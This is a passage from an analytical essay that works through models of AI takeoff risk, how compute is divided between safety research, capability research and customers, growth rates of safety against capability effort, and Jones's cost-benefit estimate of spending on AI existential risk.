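The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down therefore increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless the company learns something in the extra time. Adding 0.69 to S halves both dangers.

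Gan's model makes a more optimistic assumption about safety research than the growth models do. In it, a constant share of compute removes the same percentage of the hazard every month. In Jones's equation for knowledge, that would require an exponent of 1 on existing knowledge, and Jones assumes a lower one. The difference may be small over an 18-month takeoff, but it would matter over decades.

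### Judgements, assumptions and fitted values

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario that follows from the AI Futures Project's example, and says they aren't estimates. They have three different origins.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe with risk limits | 40% | Judgement |
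| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | Judgement |
| Starting split of compute | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumption |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Effect of compute on research speed, ε | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Increase in φ(F) over the takeoff period | Tenfold | Assumption |
| Safety learning, ψ and α | 0.5 each | Assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters of the total | Assumption |
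| Monthly safety learning, σ | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% judgement |
| Risk ceiling for all companies together | 0.0492 a month | Fitted to the 12-month delay |

σ matters most because it measures how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan derives it by treating the 40 percent judgement as the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. If σ is 0.086, a year of learning multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, which reduces 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting for a year with the first model adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

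The figure of 8.3 percent of later hazard removed by each month of safety research depends on the AI Futures Project's guess that a certain policy would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. That policy was a cap on risk, but the model applies the guess to a pause. If the pause cut the risk to 30 percent instead, σ would be 0.117, and if it cut the risk to 50 percent, σ would be 0.060. The model can't be used to check which of these guesses is right.

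### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out how productive safety research must be for a company to keep both promises.

Without any safety knowledge, use of the final model alone would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At this rate, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.) That is 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs ln(57), or about 4.05, of safety knowledge. If it put all its compute into safety research, y would be 2.74 and it would gain 0.236 of safety knowledge a month, so it would need 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, including the 18 at full speed. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no plan can keep both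 promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value implies.

That is only a minimum, because a company that puts all its compute into safety research never develops the final model. Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then develops capability on the original schedule, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research.

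At 69 percent productivity, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services, because the later years have far more compute and better models. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers, 4.1 percent, starts with 7.5 months of safety research. It is not known whether any plan works at productivity levels between 57 and 69 percent.

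The plan depends on early lessons remaining useful. A company that spends a year studying its first model may find that half of what it learned doesn't apply to its last model. In that case, the plan works only if the productivity of safety research is higher than the fitted value.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when mistakes are most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety. Pausing at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge is lost. In that case the best start is month 9.2, with a risk of 27 percent compared with 30 percent for an immediate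 pause. On these numbers, pausing too early adds little risk, but pausing too late can add more, because after about month 17 the company is holding a dangerous model and has little danger left to prevent.

Gan also tests minimum shares for customers and safety, with 25 percent of compute for safety and 7.7 percent for capability. These minimums lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten versions of how safety research might work, each with a 75 percent risk at full speed. But if safety research achieves nothing, the minimums raise the chance by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

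The 7.7 percent is included because it produces a delay of exactly 12 months, the maximum acceptable. With the 5 percent in the AI Futures Project's proposal, the same equation has the takeoff period ending at month 33, which is 15 months late. The group assumes that spillover from safety research adds the equivalent of another 5 percent, which moves the end to about month 28, within the deadline. The proposal therefore meets the group's own limit on delay only because some of the safety research also counts as capability research.

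### Risk falls from 75 to 51 percent when customers pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from. In the simplest case, it comes from compute that would have served customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, so no model is delayed. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

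| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| One change, at about month 12 | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve steps | Over a third at first, down to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three plans. Using the safety compute early works better because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all later hazard, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less when a given share of compute is taken early, because the company has less compute then and its models are worse.

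A 51 percent chance of losing control of AI is still terrible, but the plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard. It also removes about half if the risk at full speed is 25 percent, lowering that risk to 14 percent. Gan includes the 25 percent case because forecasters and surveyed AI researchers generally put the risk well below 75 percent.

The best constant share hardly depends on how productive safety research is. Gan looks for one split that would do reasonably well across 13 versions of the technology. With the same limit on customers' losses, and if customers can use any compute that capability research later frees, that split gives safety 14.5 percent. It leaves a 31 percent chance of catastrophe if the productivity of safety research is 1.5 times the fitted value, and a 97 percent chance if it is a quarter of the fitted value. In both cases, no other constant split within the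 limit would have done better. A government may therefore be able to choose a share without knowing how productive safety research is, though it would need to know this to promise a level of risk.

The government needs to know whether safety research also speeds up capability research. If it does, models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so the government could require more safety research for the same loss to customers. Not knowing this raises the risk by up to 5.9 percentage points in these tests.

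### Sensitivity to the present safety share

Nobody outside the companies knows whether 5 percent is the right starting share. Bloomberg's count put the share at 3.4 percent of staff at most, and Anthropic's one-week estimate put it at about 4 percent of compute at most.

The starting share matters because learning depends on s/s0. Suppose a government raises the safety share to 25 percent. If ψ and α are both one half, and the present share is 5 percent, learning speeds up by a factor of

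0.5 + 0.5 × √(25/5) = 1.62

The table shows the same calculation for two lower starting shares, with present learning fixed at 0.086 a month. The third column compares the hazard after 18 months with what it would be at the present share if capability advanced on the same dates. The last column gives the minimum productivity needed to keep both promises, with the same ceiling and deadline.

| Present safety share | Learning at a 25% share | Hazard after 18 months, relative to keeping the present share | Minimum productivity for both promises |
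|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times as fast | 38% | 0.57 |
| 3.4% | 1.86 times as fast | 27% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 3.0 times as fast | 5% | 0.28 |

The policy looks much better if the present share of compute used for safety research is lower. At 1 percent, the final hazard is about an eighth of what it is at 5 percent, and both promises become possible with half the productivity. This is because the model holds present learning fixed at 0.086 a month. If a company learns that much with 1 percent of its compute rather than 5 percent, each chip in safety research must contribute more, so adding chips also helps more.

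Another approach assumes that all companies are on the same learning curve and that a company with a 5 percent share learns 0.086 a month. A company with a 1 percent share then learns 72 percent as fast today, and raising its share to 25 percent speeds up its learning by a factor of 2.24 instead of 3.0. For a company starting at 3.4 percent, the factor is 1.77, so the starting share still affects the speedup, but less than under the previous approach.

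The values of ψ and α matter at least as much. Suppose the present share is known to be exactly 5 percent:

| Fraction of learning that needs no compute, ψ | Returns to safety compute, α | Learning at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.12 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.19 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 times as fast |

Changing α from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect on learning as changing the present share from 5 percent to 1 percent. An audit could measure the share, but estimating α would require comparing how much safety researchers learn when they have different amounts of compute, and there is no agreed unit for what they learn.

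### Growth in total safety effort has no effect by itself

Because y(s) depends only on safety's share of compute, a safety team that keeps its 5 percent share learns no faster when the company's total compute quadruples. The same increase doubles the speed of capability research, even without help from better models.

A modeller using Gan's equations needs the growth rates of grants, staff and safety compute only if they change safety's share of compute. At full speed, that share stays at 5 percent, so the break-even ratio is 1, but the hazard still rises about 250-fold over the takeoff period, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month.

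Oddly, the assumption implies that a safety team with a fixed number of chips learns a quarter more slowly when the company's total compute quadruples, because the team's share falls from 5 to 1.25 percent. This may be partly right, since larger models take more compute to study and the same chips may run fewer useful experiments. But the assumption also implies that if the team's compute quadrupled along with the company's, the team would learn no faster, which is hard to believe.

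Gan tests an alternative in which the part of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the company's total compute. A team with a constant 5 percent share of compute then learns 1.9 times as fast by the end of the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent with that share, and from 58 to 35 percent when safety research gets 14.5 percent of compute. The 16-point drop at the 5 percent share is almost as large as the 17-point drop from nearly tripling the safety share in the original version.

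### Customers or capability research

The company can also take extra safety compute from capability research. Customers then keep their compute, but they wait longer for better models. The takeoff period also ends later, which delays when the company can turn its capability chips over to customers. But safety researchers get more time before each new model. With the baseline numbers, moving a unit of compute from capability to safety removes 25 percent more hazard than moving it from customers to safety.

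Which source is cheaper depends largely on how much a cut delays the takeoff period, and that depends on how much capability research the company already does. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, taking one percentage point from a large share hardly slows it. Gan calculates that a point costs 0.11 months of delay when capability research has 50 percent of compute and 0.09 months when it has 65 percent. With customers losing 11.5 percent of their services, this leads to the following rule:

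| Capability research's share of compute | Where extra safety compute should come from |
|---|---|
| Below 42% | Customers |
| 42% to 64% | Customers, if they can use most of the compute that capability research frees at the end; otherwise capability research too |
| Above 64% | Capability research |

By outside estimates, OpenAI's research share was about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the recommendation for OpenAI would have changed within a year. For Anthropic, Gan uses a minimum research share of 73 percent, taken from the company's 2026 accounts, and concludes that the company should free up resources for extra safety research by slowing capability research.

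That conclusion may not hold, because the 73 percent isn't all capability research. Excluding free users lowers the share to 66 percent, and if 6 percent of that is safety research, capability research makes up about 62 percent, just below the level where the conclusion changes. The true share could also be higher, since 73 percent is a minimum. Gan accepts that a share below 64 percent can't be ruled out.

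Other evidence points toward taking the compute from capability research. The table assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute that customers get. Gan cites studies of demand for language models which suggest that, over short periods, the value of extra compute falls off faster than that. If so, taking a lot of compute from customers loses more value than the table implies. If value rises only with the fourth root of compute, some compute should come from capability research even at a 50 percent share.

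How much the choice matters also depends on the research share. At 50 percent, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point more than the best customer-funded plan does. At 65 percent, the extra reduction is 8.5 points if customers can't use the compute that capability research frees at the end.

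## The same test with the estimates of 2020 to 2026

Gan's model depends on safety's share of compute, while the growth models depend on how fast each side's effort grows. Enough estimates now exist to calculate the break-even ratio, which is the log growth of capability effort divided by the log growth of safety effort. If the ratio is below 1, the hazard falls in the long run even if growth in both efforts is equally effective.

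### Thirteen ratios, from 0.3 to 4.6

In 2020, a modeller had the Centre for Effective Altruism's figures for safety spending from 2014 to 2017, but no comparable figures for capability. The easiest substitute was the number of papers at leading AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives 1,206 papers for 2014 at AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The totals for the same four conferences in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) add up to 5,279 papers in 2020 and 6,367 in 2022. The number of papers therefore grew by 28 percent a year from 2014 to 2020, and by 23 percent a year from 2014 to 2022.

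By 2022, the modeller could also have used McAleese's first headcount of safety researchers. The other rows use estimates from the sections on money, people, papers and compute. The 35 percent for capability staff is the midpoint of one commenter's guess of 30 to 40 percent.

| Available by | Safety effort | Growth per year | Capability effort | Growth per year | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
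| 2020 | Spending on safety, 2014–2017 | 82% | Papers at four conferences, 2014–2020 | 28% | 0.4 |
| 2022 | Technical staff, McAleese's first curve | 28% | Papers at four conferences, 2014–2022 | 23% | 0.8 |
| After 2022 | ETO's safety articles, 2017–2022 | 33% | All AI articles, 2017–2022 | 17% | 0.6 |
| 2025 | Technical staff, McAleese's second curve | 21% | Capability staff, a guess | 35% | 1.6 |
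| 2025 | Technical staff, 2022–2025 | 30% | Capability staff, a guess | 35% | 1.1 |
| 2025 | All safety staff, 2022–2025 | 40% | Capability staff, a guess | 35% | 0.9 |
| 2025 | Technical staff, 2022–2025 | 30% | OpenAI's staff, 2021–2025 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 2026 | Technical staff, 2022–2025 | 30% | World AI compute since 2022 | 230% | 4.6 |
| 2026 | Grants from eight funders, 2025–2026 | 154% | Capital spending of four companies | 77% | 0.6 |
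| 2026 | Grants from eight funders, 2025–2026 | 154% | OpenAI's compute bill | 213% | 1.2 |
| 2026 | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2025 | 109% | Their other papers | 27% | 0.3 |
| 2026 | Safety papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 107% | Their other papers | 22% | 0.3 |
| 2026 | Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 48% | Their other papers | 22% | 0.5 |

Some of these ratios depend on choices discussed earlier. If technical staff grows by McAleese's fitted 21 percent instead of 30, the ratio is 3.0 against OpenAI's staff and 6.3 against compute. If the grants include new funders, the ratio against capital spending falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

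Whether hazard rises or falls depends on which row is used. If both kinds of effort have an effectiveness of 1, hazard rises by about 150 percent a year using the estimates for technical staff and world compute, but falls by about 39 percent a year using those for papers at the three conferences.

### Which rows compare like with like

The rows that use papers on both sides are the closest match, because the same people apply the same method to safety papers and other papers. Silva's count is also a check on the three-conference count in the section on papers. Silva argues that safety research ignores harm to Black communities, and sorted 69,290 papers by subject to test this. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and the resulting ratio of 0.28 is close to the 0.33 from the three conferences.

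The two counts aren't independent, because they share three conferences and both use DeepSeek models to classify titles and abstracts. Silva did test the labels against a different model. In a sample of cases where the models disagreed, a human reader agreed with the study's label 73 percent of the time.

Silva's data also show the effect of changing only the definition of safety. The study puts fairness, privacy and similar subjects in a separate ethics category, which grew by 31 percent a year. Counting ethics as safety raises the ratio from 0.28 to 0.50, close to the 0.56 from ETO's broad count. Much of the disagreement between ETO and the conference counts may therefore come from their definitions.

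Even Silva's narrow category is much wider than work on losing control of AI. Only 28 of its 2,182 safety papers are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These topics are the closest to the catastrophes in race models. Twenty-eight papers over six years are too few to estimate a growth rate reliably.

All the paper ratios also miss unpublished capability research, so the true ratio at the leading companies could be far above 0.3.

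The three rows that compare safety staff with capability staff use the same unit, but they are weak evidence because the capability figure is a guess. Combining its lowest and highest values with those for technical safety staff (16 and 56 percent a year) gives ratios from 0.6 to 2.3, so this comparison can't settle whether safety or capability staff are growing faster. The OpenAI row has a different fault, since it compares researchers at dozens of safety organisations with everyone at one company, including its sales team.

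Both money rows compare dollars with dollars, but grant promises are a different kind of spending from data centres or a compute bill. Changing only the capability figure moves the ratio from 0.6 to 1.2, which reverses the answer.

The row with the highest ratio, 4.6, compares people with chips. A modeller can make that comparison, but "equally effective" has no natural meaning in it. At this ratio, a 1 percent rise in safety staff must lower hazard 4.6 times as much as a 1 percent rise in compute raises it. That may be easier to achieve than the ratio suggests, because safety researchers also get more compute each year.

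The table has no row with compute on both sides, because Anthropic's one-week estimate gives no growth rate.

### Changes over time

The ratio seems to double from 0.4 in 2020 to 0.8 in 2022, but this doesn't show that safety work slowed, because the 2020 row uses money and the 2022 row uses people. Money was growing much faster than the number of people. McAleese's two curves aren't a reliable sign of a slowdown either, because he changed his method between them.

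Silva's paper counts use one measure throughout, and their ratio is 0.27 for 2020 to 2023 and 0.28 for 2023 to 2025. Safety papers grew about twice as fast in the later period, but so did the other papers. The choice of measure therefore matters far more than the choice of year in these data.

The break-even ratio also depends on the form of the hazard equation. It applies when each 1% rise in capability raises hazard by a fixed percentage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a more cautious assumption in a model where hazard depends on consumption. In one version, hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to hazard every year instead of the same percentage.

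If capability worked this way, steady growth in safety knowledge, however slow, would eventually make the hazard fall, because it keeps removing a fixed percentage of the hazard. If safety knowledge grew as fast as technical staff, at 30 percent a year, the hazard would peak within four years however fast capability grew. Judging the long run by the ratio of 4.6 would then give the wrong answer. There is no more evidence for this form than for the other one.

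### How long it takes to reach one third

Even a favourable growth rate may be too slow to matter. Suppose safety's share of the total is now 3.4 percent, as in Bloomberg's count of staff at four companies, and the target is one third, as Bengio and his co-authors proposed for research budgets.

At 3.4 percent, there are about 3.5 units of safety effort for every 100 units of everything else. At one third, there are 50. Safety effort therefore has to grow 14.2 times as much as everything else, and the time this takes is

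years = ln(14.2) / (growth of safety effort − growth of everything else)

with both growth rates in logarithms. A difference of 0.10 is 10 log points. Growth of 44 percent a year is about 10 log points faster than growth of 30 percent, for example, and the target is then about 27 years away.

The table also includes the gap between grants and capital spending from 2025 to 2026, first for the eight established funders and then for all funders. The 6 percent starting point is Anthropic's one-week estimate of the share of research compute that goes to safety. This measure suits a target for research budgets better than safety's share of all staff.

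| Safety effort grows faster by | From 3.4% to one third | From 6% to one third | A 3.4% share after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 log points a year | 27 years | 21 years | 3.9% |
| 36 log points (eight funders) | 7.4 years | 5.7 years | 5.7% |
| 62 log points (all funders) | 4.3 years | 3.3 years | 8.1% |

These times are only illustrative, because they apply a gap measured in money to a share measured in staff, and grants have grown much faster than the number of safety researchers. But all the times are longer than the 18-month takeoff period in the pacing models. Gan cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months, so the real period could be shorter.

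To get from 3.4 percent to one third in 18 months, safety effort would need an annual growth factor 5.9 times that of everything else. If everything else quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's compute did in 2024 and 2025, safety effort would have to grow about 23-fold a year.

In Gan's equations, differences in growth rates have little effect over such a short time. Suppose a company starts the takeoff period with 5 percent of its compute in safety research. If its safety compute grows 10 log points a year faster than the rest, the company learns about 4 percent faster at the end of the period than at the start. With the largest gap in the table, it learns 27 percent faster. If it instead raises that share to one third on the first day, it learns 79 percent faster from then on.

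Decisions by companies can change the safety share much faster than growth does. Anthropic raised the broad safety share of staff at the four companies from 3.4 to 4.8 percent by reassigning about 150 engineers. With a growth advantage of 10 log points a year, the same rise would have taken about 3.6 years.

Growth matters more before the takeoff period begins, so the value of a growth estimate depends on how far away takeoff is. If takeoff were five years away and safety effort kept growing 36 log points faster, its share would rise from 3.4 to about 18 percent by then. With a 10-point advantage, it would reach only 5.5 percent. Safety researchers would also have had five more years to learn things that might help.

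### How much spending is worthwhile

Growth rates can't show whether the world spends enough on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses that question with the methods governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

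In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After some years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending lowers the chance that it does:

remaining risk = starting risk × [1 − f + f × (1 − q)^G]

Here f is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, q is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would remove, and G is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. People choose the level of spending at which a little more safety is worth as much as the consumption they give up for it.

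| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

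In the baseline case, Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, to 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the total risk.

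Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. With starting risks of up to 10 percent, the share in which spending at least 1 percent was best rose to 86.5 percent. If people valued future generations as much as one extra population the size of today's, that share was 84.2 percent.

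Jones doesn't claim to know the right amount. In an article by Gilson (2026), he says he can't tell exactly what it is.

### Every grant total is far below 1 percent of GDP

A GDP of $85,000 per person comes to about $29 trillion for about 340 million Americans, so 1 percent is $290 billion a year, and somewhat more now that the economy has grown. The highest total for safety grants, Manifund's expected $1.85 billion for 2026, is 0.6 percent of that $290 billion, even though it includes donors outside the United States.

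No plausible correction to the grant total closes this gap. Suppose Anthropic spends $790 million a year on safety compute, the most that its accounts and one-week estimate suggest, and OpenAI spends 3.5 percent of its $50 billion compute bill on safety. Adding both amounts and the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute brings the total to about $4.5 billion, or 1.5 percent of the $290 billion. Even if OpenAI spent its entire compute bill on safety, the total would be less than a fifth of the $290 billion.

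At their average growth rate since 2014, 79 percent a year, grants would take about nine years to reach $290 billion and close the gap. At the eight funders' latest rate, 154 percent a year, they would take more than five years.

If Jones is right that 1 percent of GDP is worth spending, disagreements about how to count grants don't matter, because they change the estimate of how fast safety spending is growing but not whether it is anywhere near that level.

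### When the best amount is zero

The main objection to Jones's result is that it depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. Jones's approximate test is to multiply the number of years by q and by what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing.

At the baseline, the numbers are 10, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If spending is a fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The first dollar is the most effective one in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either.

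The AI safety field probably couldn't spend $290 billion a year well any time soon. At the $300,000 per researcher that the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed in 2017, that would pay for almost a million people, and McAleese counted about 1,100 in the whole field in 2025. Much of the money could go to compute instead, but experienced people would still have to decide which experiments to run. Jones's q is a single number that has to account for all of this.

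The recommended amounts also look too large. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 6 percent a year over ten years. Yet the baseline plan costs 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years and removes only two thirds of that risk. The equation seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one.

If the cost of all ten years is counted, the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. The original results then apply to starting risks ten times as high, so the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent. Across the ranges in Jones's simulation, only about one in seven combinations of inputs would justify any spending, down from two in three. If the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, about half would. The abstract of Jones's chapter in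 *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) still includes the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP can be justified in most scenarios.

That conclusion is easier to defend for someone who thinks the risk is well above 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At either figure, optimal spending in the corrected model is still far more than 1 percent of GDP, if that spending is as effective as in the baseline.

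Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. With a life valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.085 percentage points. That means removing about a twelfth of the risk if it is 1 percent, or less than a hundredth if it is 10 percent.

The requirement for current spending is much lower. The $1.85 billion expected in 2026 is about $5.40 per American, so counting only the benefit to Americans, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in two million.
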